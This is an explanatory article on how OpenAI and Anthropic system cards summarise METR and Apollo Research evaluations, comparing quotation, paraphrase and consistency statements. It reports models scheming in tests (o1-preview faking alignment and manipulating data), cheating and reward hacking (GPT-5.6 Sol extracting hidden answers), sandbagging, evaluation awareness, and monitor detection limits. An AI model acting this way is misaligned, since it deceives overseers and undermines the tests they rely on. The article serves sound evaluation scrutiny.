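# How OpenAI and Anthropic report METR and Apollo Research findings in their system cards

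## Evaluators, developers and the documents they publish

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for danger and why the developer decided to release it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish cards with their major releases, and some of Anthropic's exceed 200 pages. Most readers are outside researchers, journalists, officials and companies deciding whether to use the model, and they cannot run the tests themselves. OpenAI collects its cards on its *Deployment safety* site, which it says is meant to share how deployed models perform in evaluations, which risks the company measures and what it does to improve.

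The developer runs most of the tests reported in a system card, and outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, run the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and Apollo Research. Apollo and another evaluator, METR, have each tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic over several years. Both also publish under their own names, so a reader can often compare the developer's description of a test with the evaluator's.

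Outside findings can influence a release decision because both companies have written policies on dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each policy describes capability levels, for instance in biology or automated AI research, at which the company says it will take stronger precautions. Evaluators don't always address those levels directly. METR wrote that it did not believe OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, but it said that its work on Claude Opus 5.5 did not check compliance with any particular threshold.

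### METR and Apollo Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates* page, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and it took its present name that December. It tested GPT-4 in March 2023, when it was still ARC Evals.

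METR mainly measures autonomous capability, meaning how much a model can do without a person guiding it, from small edits to a program up to a whole research project. In 2026 its tests for the two companies have concentrated on AI research, since models that could build better models might greatly speed up progress. METR (2026) asked whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. One of the five tasks was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR has also begun to study whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice.

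Apollo Research, which announced itself in May 2023, mainly tests AI models for deception, though its tests also cover sabotage. Its *About Apollo* page describes its central concern as scheming, which it defines as an advanced AI system covertly pursuing objectives its developers did not intend. To test for deception, Apollo puts a model in an invented situation where deceiving someone would be useful and records what the model does. In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to label data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models, and Apollo counted how often it falsified the labels. Apollo used 14 tasks for GPT-4o in 2024, 26 evaluations for GPT-5 in 2025 and six test environments for Astra in 2026.

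The two organisations are funded differently. METR runs on donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments from donors over six months. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it "does not accept compensation for this work", and it describes its recent agreements with Anthropic as unpaid. It adds that it cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. AI companies do give it access to their models and large amounts of free use. A developer that disliked METR's work could withhold both, so declining payment removes only some of the pressure a developer could put on METR.

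Apollo also started with philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $2,178,700 for its general support, after an earlier round in June 2023. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. One reason it gave was that market demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. Investors funded a new product arm, which builds software for monitoring AI agents and is first seeking customers among companies at the frontier of developing or using them. Some of the companies whose models Apollo tests are therefore possible customers. Apollo reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and have a mandate to put the mission first. Philanthropy continues to pay for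 part of the research. Apollo Research's *Our blog* also lists a November 2025 statement of its norms on conflicts of interest.

### Terms that recur in the findings

During training, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Evaluators often receive one saved before training ends, so the model they test can differ from the one released to the public. In 2025, for example, Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

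METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Such a wide range is typical because few tasks are long enough to test the strongest models, and METR staff now consider this problem to be growing. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

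Most of the remaining terms come from Apollo. In-context scheming is a model's covert pursuit of a goal that it found or was given in its prompt. In one example on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, OpenAI's o1-preview manipulated task data so that an action that went against its overseers' wishes would look acceptable. Some tests for scheming include a goal nudge, an instruction that presses the model to pursue its goal above all else. In its December 2024 paper on six leading models, Apollo found that several of them could scheme "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal", and a summary that omits this condition makes a stronger claim than the paper does.

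Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Evaluators can look for stated awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. GPT-6 Astra expressed such awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high setting for reasoning effort. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, such as getting sums wrong after reading that a high mathematics score will lead to restrictions. Apollo reported evidence of sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

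### From test to publication

In September 2026, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results can be checked. The finding became public in November.

Evaluators first get access to an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about the model, and they discuss it only by codename (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic let METR's software send requests to the model, answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for interview.

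The access and information a developer provides at this stage limit what an evaluator can find. METR (2026) based its assessment of the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, primarily on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and supplemented these with a few of its own tests. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. It had not been able to read the chain of thought of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. Apollo has since arranged much longer access. A November 2026 notice beside Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) describes a pilot with OpenAI that involves six evaluators for four months.

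An evaluator's scoring choices can change a result before the developer reports it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate beyond 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours with a very wide margin of error. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement, and quoting only one of them omits the most important part of the result.

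The evaluator next writes a private text for the developer. METR drafted a summary of its work on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final wording (METR, 2026). Sometimes the private document is a separate and fuller one. According to METR's description, reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies in its May 2026 study of AI agents used inside those companies. Each company could then approve the non-public evidence that would appear publicly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote its own post, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve.

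The agreed text on Mythos 5.2 went into the system card, which Anthropic released on November 9. A card's executive summary shortens the evaluator's pages to a sentence or so. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the summary's one sentence on outside testing of the model's AI research abilities does not name METR. A launch announcement has even less room. Near the top, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions METR only as one of the evaluators that tested the model before release. Caveats are the most likely to be cut at this stage, since they take up space and the conclusion can be stated without them.

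METR put the Mythos 5.2 text on its own site on the day of the release. The text notes that METR's observations date from September 23, nearly seven weeks earlier, and directs readers to an assessment of research at Anthropic, published on November 5, which drew on much more internal information. The system card's summary does not mention that METR had learned more since its original observations.

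Developers can revise a system card after publishing it. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026. It corrected scores on a medical test that it had run with the wrong configuration, rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded, and removed a chart from that section. The card's change log records these edits, but anyone quoting from memory or an old copy may use outdated wording.

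### Which tests have two published accounts

The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic models from GPT-4 onwards and shows only whether each document exists. In the fourth column, "Yes" marks entries confirmed by the card itself or by METR's statement that its text comes from the card. "Per METR" marks entries based on METR's general remark that system cards contain further discussion of its tests, and "Per Apollo" marks entries based on Apollo's list of the cards in which its tests appear. In the last column, a "report" is METR's own account and a "summary" is a few lines on Apollo's site. Dates are those of the card or, where METR was the only evaluator, of METR's report.

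| Date | Model | Evaluator | Test in the system card? | Evaluator's own account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | METR (as ARC Evals) | Per METR | Report, also covering Claude |
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | METR, Apollo | Per METR and Apollo | Report; summary |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview | METR, Apollo | Per METR and Apollo | Report; summary |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | METR | Per METR | Report |
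| Dec 2024 | o1 | METR, Apollo | Per METR and Apollo | Report (Jan 2025); summary and research paper |
| Jan 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (later version) | METR | Per METR | Report, shared with o1 |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR, Apollo | Per METR and Apollo | Report; summary |
| Apr 2025 | Claude 3.7 | METR | Per METR | Report |
| Apr 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR, Apollo | Per METR and Apollo | Report; summary |
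| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Apollo | Per Apollo | Summary |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR, Apollo | Per METR and Apollo | Report; summary |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo | Per Apollo | Summary |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR, Apollo | Per METR and Apollo | Report; summary |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Apollo | Per Apollo | Summary |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Apollo | Per Apollo | Summary |
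| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | Per Apollo | Summary (no formal assessment) |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Apollo | Per Apollo | Summary |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Apollo | Per Apollo | Summary |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | METR | Yes | Report |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, Apollo | Apollo: yes; METR: per METR | Report (Jun 2026); summary |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | Yes | Report |
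| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | Yes | None on Apollo's list |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Yes | Report |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Yes | Report |

Some of the "yes" entries are based on very little text. OpenAI lists Apollo under its own heading in the sandbagging section of the GPT-5.6 card's contents. Anthropic credits METR by name in the summary of the card that covers Mythos 5, and again for Mythos 5.1.

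The documents in the last column also differ greatly in depth. METR's reports describe its access, its methods and the reasons for its conclusions. Apollo's summaries are mostly a sentence or two long, so for many Apollo tests the developer's card is the main public record. Apollo's research papers provide some of the missing detail. The December 2024 paper covers six models, including o1.

A model's absence from an evaluator's list is weak evidence that no account exists. METR's list of evaluation reports runs to September 22, 2026, but omits two pages that METR had already published on its own site, one on Mythos 5.1 and one on its tests of Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). For December 2025 to April 2026, the list has no METR report on any of the four OpenAI models that Apollo tested, but such accounts may still exist.

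## Quoting and paraphrasing an evaluator's findings

A developer that describes an outside test in a system card can use a verbatim summary, which reproduces the evaluator's wording and marks it as such, or an attributed paraphrase, which describes the findings in the developer's own words and names the evaluator. Readers can learn something from either form about who chose the words, but less than they might expect.

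A verbatim summary shows that the evaluator accepted the wording, but the evaluator may not have chosen all of it. Anthropic could edit METR's draft on Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR signed off on it, and could later do the same with the text on Mythos 5.2. Readers see only the agreed version, so they cannot tell how much Anthropic changed, if anything. METR's approval is still some evidence that the summary is accurate, since METR would share the blame for a misleading sentence.

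Clearly marking an evaluator's findings matters because "we" in a system card normally means the developer. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists METR's report as a separate section (2.3.6) of the Mythos 5.2 card.

An attributed paraphrase gives less assurance, because when OpenAI writes that METR believes something, a reader knows only that OpenAI attributes the belief to METR. The wording can still come largely from the evaluator. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces METR's main measurement with a sentence almost identical to one in METR's own report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, except that METR wrote "we" where the card has "METR". The same passage refers readers to the card's first table for a list of OpenAI's assurances, but that list is the eighteenth table. In METR's later report, a very similar list is the first table. METR probably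 supplied a draft that OpenAI adapted. The passage is still an attributed paraphrase, because OpenAI did not mark any of it as METR's wording.

### Five parts of a faithful summary

Whoever chose the words, a faithful summary of an outside test should include five things:

1. The verdict, at the evaluator's own level of confidence. METR began its judgement on whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research with "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely". Without the first four words, the judgement would sound much firmer.
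2. The numbers, with their ranges. A range shows how much a result might move if the evaluator had used different tasks. It needs some care, since METR points out that the errors in its time horizons for different models are highly correlated. Two overlapping ranges therefore do not show that two models are equally capable.
3. The test conditions. These include which version the evaluator tested, how long it had, whether it could read the model's reasoning and whether the prompt contained a goal nudge. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days and could see the reasoning.
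4. The limits that the evaluator stated. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. A reader who saw only the scores might mistake them for a ceiling.
5. Any recommendation, together with the developer's response. Evaluators often make none, in which case there is nothing to leave out.

A summary's length is a poor guide to whether it meets this test, because a page about methods can omit the most important limitation even when a single clause would have been enough to state it.

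### METR's GPT-5 findings in OpenAI's card

OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card on August 7, 2025, and METR lists its own report under the same date. OpenAI describes METR's findings in section 6.1.3.7 of the online card, numbered 5.1.3.7 in another edition. The section covers gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering. METR discussed the findings again in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report in November 2025 and in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

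METR evaluated the model for three weeks. OpenAI says it gave METR all the key background information it requested and let METR read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. OpenAI reports the main test conditions but does not say in this section whether METR tested the final version or an earlier checkpoint.

#### The four conclusions and the margin

OpenAI reported that METR had "tentatively" reached four conclusions about gpt-5-thinking. METR thought the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, unlikely to be able to seriously mislead researchers about its capabilities or sabotage AI development, and unlikely to be capable of rogue replication. It also judged that these three conclusions held with some margin and would probably still hold after some further incremental development.

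OpenAI preserved METR's level of confidence but left out some definitions. METR defines rogue replication as an AI system's ability to acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and to avoid shutdown. METR measures the tenfold speed-up against researchers who have no AI assistance, but a reader of the card could easily assume the comparison was with researchers already using AI tools. A tenfold gain over unaided work is easier to achieve, and METR thought even that unlikely, so the omission makes METR's finding sound less reassuring than it was. OpenAI had no obvious reason to want that and was probably just saving space.

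The card makes a more consequential omission when it describes the margin. It defines incremental development as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to gpt-5-thinking. METR's definition also requires that there be no meaningful, risk-relevant change to the model's architecture or affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has). If OpenAI built a slightly better model and gave it much wider access to internal systems, someone relying on the card might wrongly think that METR's margin covered it.

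METR later found that its own definition was circular, because it expressed the margin as a gain in capability, and a developer learns the size of that gain only after building the model. In November METR switched to asking what OpenAI might develop over the next six months. It also judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the kind of low-risk increment it had meant. METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had risen by about 18% since GPT-5, compared with about 50% from o3 to GPT-5.

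#### The time horizon

OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking's time horizon as around 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR gives 2 hours 17 minutes, so the difference is only rounding. METR is no stricter about its own figures. Its Codex-Max report gives that model's horizon as 2h42m, about 2h40m and around 2h45m in different places. Keeping the interval mattered far more than the rounding, because the interval extends from below o3's central estimate of 1 hour 30 minutes to three times that estimate.

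OpenAI also kept the important qualification that the model may have been close to the highest score METR's tasks could measure, which would make the time horizon estimate too low. However, METR had identified at least seven tasks that the model never completed and was confident that these failures reflected real limits on its ability.

The section's text omits METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five. METR reported in November that this was 26 minutes for GPT-5. The shorter figure is useful for readers who might otherwise take "2h15m" to mean that the model could be relied on for two hours of work.

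#### The search for sandbagging

METR used another AI model, o4-mini, as a monitor to search records of 789 runs for signs of sandbagging. OpenAI reported that the monitor found no clear evidence of it. OpenAI also included less favourable results from METR's manual reading. The model under evaluation sometimes reasoned that it was being tested, and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It once correctly identified the exact METR task it was working on, though in other runs it guessed the wrong test or organisation.

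The strength of the 789 figure as evidence depends on how often the monitor would have detected sandbagging if there had been any, and the card gives no detection rate. METR reported in November that a different monitor, built on GPT-5, caught 79% of artificial examples. METR also said then that GPT-5's reasoning had contained "non-standard language", odd wording that can make reasoning harder to interpret. OpenAI's section does not mention this, although the search depended on the monitor interpreting text correctly.

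OpenAI included METR's main reservation that it had not taken rigorous precautions against sandbagging and that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests. METR thought doing so was probably well beyond current models, but expected to need much more rigorous methods as models approached dangerous levels of capability.

#### OpenAI's assurances

METR's confidence also depended on what OpenAI told it. A table in the card lists three assumptions that METR considered important, each supported by two assertions from OpenAI. OpenAI asserted, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that no direct training pressure had encouraged the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance.

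Publishing the table was good practice because it lets readers see that part of the outside assessment came from inside the company. OpenAI wrote that this information gave METR much higher confidence than in earlier pre-release tests, and METR's progress report confirms that OpenAI's answers raised its confidence.

OpenAI does not state plainly in the section that nobody outside the company had checked the answers. In the equivalent table for Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had "not independently verified" the statements and assumed that they were true. The word "assertion" in OpenAI's card suggests this too, but a hurried reader could take "METR requested and reviewed the information" to mean that METR had confirmed it.

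#### Testing too late

Near the end of the section, OpenAI reported METR's criticism that if METR had found serious risks, the best time to act on them would have passed by the time it received access. A model that can sabotage research or speed it up dangerously poses those risks as soon as the company uses it internally, and thieves could steal it before release. METR therefore recommended assessing these risks before or during training, with a margin for further development.

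OpenAI kept both the criticism and the recommendation, though it could easily have cut this passage. The passage has no bearing on whether gpt-5-thinking was dangerous, and it makes any test conducted shortly before a launch less reassuring. OpenAI did not say whether it would follow the recommendation, so the last part of the five-part test is only half met.

#### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI mentions it once in its section on METR, saying that METR's full report includes examples of "reward hacking and other misalignment". The section does not describe any examples, give a count or explain how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

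METR's progress report gave cheating more prominence than OpenAI's card did. In one sentence on its review of GPT-5's reasoning, METR reported that sandbagging was unlikely and that the review "also detected many cases of the model cheating". OpenAI's card has two paragraphs on the reassuring finding about sandbagging and mentions the cheating only in passing.

Cheating matters partly because it affects the measurements, as the three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. For Codex-Max, METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Marking those 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3h48m to about 2h45m. Readers can't tell from the card whether the effect was larger or smaller for GPT-5.

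Cheating is also evidence about a model's behaviour. In the progress report, METR argued that AI systems know users don't want this sort of cheating and do it anyway. Some readers will care about this behaviour at least as much as the time horizon.

In fairness to OpenAI, it placed METR's results among its tests of whether a model could improve AI systems, which were about what GPT-5 could do. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI acknowledged that its efforts to stop the model from deceiving and cheating were "not perfect", and published its own measurements of deception, including a rate of 17% on coding tasks, compared with 47% for o3. It also reported Apollo's tests of covert and deceptive actions. A reader of the whole card would know that the problem existed, but not that METR had found many cases of it.

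### The GPT-4o and o1-preview cards

Compared with OpenAI's two 2024 cards, the GPT-5 section looks unusually full in some respects and less so in others. The table applies the five-part test to the passages on METR and Apollo in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (October 2024 edition) and *o1 system card* (September 2024), the second of which covers o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini.

| Part | METR on GPT-4o | Apollo on GPT-4o | METR on o1-preview | Apollo on o1-preview |
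|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | No significant increase over GPT-4 | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming | Not above the best public model | Capable of simple in-context scheming, but not, in Apollo's subjective view, of catastrophic scheming |
| Numbers | Results in a chart, none in the text | Ratings in five categories | Results in a chart; some progress on 2 of 7 AI research tasks | Ratings in five categories; no rate for deceptive behaviour |
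| Test conditions | 86 tasks with a simple agent, after release | 14 tasks with basic agents, after release | Dates of access, models tested and agent designs | 14 tasks, some with a strong goal nudge |
| Limits | None stated | Modest effort to bring out the model's abilities | No confident upper bound; results probably too low | Tests not designed to rule out catastrophic scheming |
| Recommendation | None | None | None | Monitor the chain of thought in high-stakes uses |

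#### GPT-4o

The METR passage in the GPT-4o system card is a single paragraph, and the August edition was even less detailed. A forum post also titled *GPT-4o system card* preserves the August wording. In that version, OpenAI described METR's tasks, explained that METR compared the models with people working under different time limits, and directed readers to METR's report, but did not say what METR had found.

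In the October edition, OpenAI added the sentence about no significant increase over GPT-4. It also changed the number of tasks from 77 to 86 and task families from 30 to 31. It dropped the word "simple" from the August phrase "simple elicitation attempts", which referred to METR's efforts to get the best performance from the model. METR may have done more work in the meantime, so the change could be a correct update, but a reader would notice it only by comparing the two editions.

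The added verdict is also narrower than METR's own description. A comment under the forum post quotes METR's ranking, which put GPT-4o ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4-Turbo but a little behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This ranking is compatible with no significant increase over GPT-4, since a small gain can fall within the margin of error. But OpenAI's sentence covers only the lack of a significant increase, not where GPT-4o ranked among other models.

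Readers of the same card could also mistake one of OpenAI's own results for a METR finding. OpenAI lists a score of zero in ten trials on "machine learning engineering tasks from METR", but it ran that test itself using METR's tasks.

The Apollo paragraph is about as short as METR's, but an accompanying table makes it more informative. The table lists GPT-4o as strong at reasoning about others' beliefs in simple question-and-answer tests, moderate at knowledge about itself, and weak in the three categories that required it to apply such reasoning. A "strong" rating required passing at least half the tasks at the hardest level. The only warning that the "weak" ratings might have been too low is a note beneath the table about the modest effort to bring out the model's abilities.

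#### o1-preview

One month after the GPT-4o card first appeared, OpenAI gave both evaluators much more space in a card covering o1-preview. It listed the dates METR received each model. On September 3, METR received the version of o1-preview that the card discusses, and it stopped testing on September 9, so its conclusions are based on about six days' work.

METR's finding was reassuring because the new models did no better on its tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI then explained at length why this was weak evidence. METR had seen strong reasoning and planning, and scores had risen substantially after a little work on the scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR believed its results underestimated what the models could do with more computation or a little further training. OpenAI also noted that slow access to the models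 had made one comparison imprecise.

The Apollo passage is the only one of the four that includes a recommendation. Apollo had put o1-preview in invented situations where its assigned goal conflicted with its developers' goals. In one version, the model found evidence that the developers would deploy it only if it complied with their goals. In the other, it found that they had already deployed it and were supervising it very little. Apollo found that o1-preview sometimes pretended to share the developers' goals during testing so that it could pursue its own later.

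When OpenAI described this experiment, it mentioned the goal nudge and explained that nobody had told the model to deceive. It said only that the behaviour occurred "sometimes", which could mean two runs in a hundred or half of them. Apollo advised basic chain-of-thought monitoring when models act as agents in high-stakes work, such as automated AI research. OpenAI replied that such monitoring was an area of continuing research with open challenges, but made no commitment.

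#### How the practice has changed

METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o after OpenAI had released the text version, so their findings could not have influenced that release. METR tested GPT-5 before release, and all of its 2026 summaries for Anthropic also describe pre-release tests. An evaluator that tests a model before release may still have too little time, as happened with o1-preview, when testing lasted six days.

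The evidence behind METR's verdicts has also changed. In 2024 it came mostly from METR's own tasks, but by 2026 METR relied much more on what developers told it, as with Mythos 5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire. An account of the test conditions therefore has to cover the developer's statements as well as the model and the tasks. The passage in the GPT-4o card mentioned no answers from OpenAI, so readers did not need to ask whether METR had verified them.

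Anthropic's 2026 cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 also differ from OpenAI's older ones in that METR drafted the passages about its own work. In 2025, Anthropic had also quoted Apollo's summary of tests on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Using the evaluator's own words prevents the developer from misstating a finding it has misunderstood, but the agreed text may still omit something readers need.

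### When a paraphrase is more complete than a quotation

Quoting has an advantage over paraphrasing when the exact strength of a claim matters. In the o1-preview card, OpenAI reported that Apollo "subjectively believes" the model could not cause a catastrophe by scheming. A careless paraphrase would have lost "subjectively." OpenAI preserved the word, but a reader of a paraphrase has to find the evaluator's own text to confirm that such a qualifier was kept.

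A paraphrase can be more complete than a quotation. METR fairly summarised its o1-preview work in one sentence, saying that the models did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it could not confidently establish an upper bound on their capabilities. OpenAI's paraphrase includes both points, along with METR's reasons for caution and its belief that the results were too low. If OpenAI had quoted METR's sentence instead, it might have looked more scrupulous while telling readers less.

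Selective quotation can mislead even when the quoted words are accurate. In its summary on Mythos 5, METR wrote that its tasks could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and in the next sentence it described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". Quoting only the second sentence would mislead readers about how much METR knew.

Evaluators also leave things out when they summarise their own findings. METR's progress report mentions GPT-5's cheating but gives no time horizon for the model. The summary in the Codex-Max report repeats METR's conclusions on GPT-5 about automated AI research and rogue replication but omits the one about sabotage, which METR had decided not to assess fully for the newer model. OpenAI's longer paraphrase includes all three conclusions, the time horizon and its interval. A quotation from METR's progress report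 would have served readers better than this paraphrase only on the subject of cheating.

A quotation can also be attached to the wrong claim. In the o1-preview card, OpenAI wrote that the model sometimes manipulated data to make its actions look acceptable, and supported this with a quotation from the model. A few lines later, the card uses the same quotation to show an earlier version of the model searching its files for signs of supervision. The quotation fits only the later claim, because it describes checking a directory and doesn't mention altering data. The first use was probably a copying error. For that first claim, OpenAI's paraphrase was a better guide to Apollo's finding than the quotation, which was misleading.

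## Saying that outside results are consistent with the developer's view

A consistency statement is a sentence reporting only that an outside evaluator's results agree with the developer's own conclusion. Anthropic put one in the executive summary of each of its system cards for Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Quotation and paraphrase can distort a finding, but they give some of it, whereas readers of a consistency statement have to look elsewhere for what the evaluator found.

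The phrase "consistent with" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the outside result does not contradict the developer's conclusion, that the result supports the conclusion, or that the evaluator endorses it. A result supports a conclusion only if it is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. For example, a broken thermometer that always shows 37°C gives a reading consistent with good health, but the reading doesn't support that conclusion, because a patient with a fever would get the same one.

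An evaluator endorses a conclusion when it judges the conclusion to be correct. It can do so even when its tests provide little support, for example by relying on how earlier models performed. Its tests can also support a conclusion it does not endorse, perhaps because it did not study the threshold the developer had in mind.

### How much a reassuring result should count

A result can be consistent with a claim but give it little support, as an invented example shows. Suppose that before any outside test the odds are 9 to 1 that a model is below a dangerous level of capability, so that out of 1,000 such models, 900 are below the threshold and 100 are above it. An evaluator can use either of two tests. Both give a reassuring result for 95% of the models below the threshold, but the weak test also gives one for 60% of the models above it, compared with 5% for the strong test.

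| Invented example | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring results among the 900 models below the threshold | 855 | 855 |
| Reassuring results among the 100 models above the threshold | 60 | 5 |
| Chance that a model is below the threshold, before the test | 90% | 90% |
| The same chance after a reassuring result | 855 of 915, about 93% | 855 of 860, over 99% |
| The same chance after a worrying result | 45 of 85, about 53% | 45 of 140, about 32% |

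The same calculation is quicker with odds. A reassuring result multiplies the starting odds that the model is below the threshold by the ratio of the two reassurance rates. For the weak test that ratio is 95 to 60, or about 1.6, so odds of 9 to 1 become about 14 to 1. For the strong test it is 95 to 5, or 19, so the odds become 171 to 1. After either test, a developer could truthfully write that outside testing was consistent with the model being below the threshold. But the chance that the model is above it is about 11 times greater after the weak test than after the strong one.

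Readers need to know how a dangerous model would have performed to tell the two tests apart. Developers and evaluators rarely publish an estimate, though Anthropic came close with CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to find the causes of real technical problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so it treats a lower score as evidence that a model could not replace them. Readers may doubt the 85% figure, but they know which scores Anthropic would have found worrying.

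The calculation also assumes that the evaluator learned something new. If the evaluator bases its view largely on benchmark scores that the developer supplied and had already used to reach its own conclusion, their agreement adds much less, because the same evidence is counted twice. This is a concern for METR's 2026 work, much of which relied on information from the companies.

### Claude Mythos 5

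Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 with a single system card, because they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote on page 3 that the model remained well below the company's human engineers in automated AI research and that its capabilities were on the expected trendline. It added: "External testing from AI safety researchers at METR was consistent with this conclusion." METR's findings are in section 2.3.8, which starts on page 50.

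METR concluded that Mythos 5 was likely unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". This does not contradict Anthropic's claim on page 3, but it is weaker, because a model could fail to automate whole projects and still come close to a good engineer on most of the work. METR did not say how far below human engineers the model was.

METR's tests gave Anthropic's conclusion some support, because the two organisations saw a similar weakness in different settings. METR found that Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions and, in a separate open-ended research task, made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise. Anthropic had noticed in its own work that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. The model's scores were not reassuring, however. On METR's hardest software tasks, it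 generally outperformed an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved.

It is hard to say how much this consistency means. METR chose a minimal set of tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks did not provide one. A model above Anthropic's threshold might also have done well on them, so they resemble the weak test in the invented example. Anthropic's own automated research tasks had the same problem. Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one of them, and Anthropic no longer relied on these tasks to show that a model was safe.

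METR and Anthropic also seem to agree about the trend, since METR described the advance as roughly on-trend, but they may have meant different things. Anthropic tracks progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, about as far above the line fitted to earlier models as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic considered this the expected trend because it treated Mythos Preview as a single jump that had moved the whole line up. METR did not explain how it drew its own trend. It said that Anthropic had shared a small amount of extra evidence suggesting that METR's reading was correct, so the two views were not fully independent.

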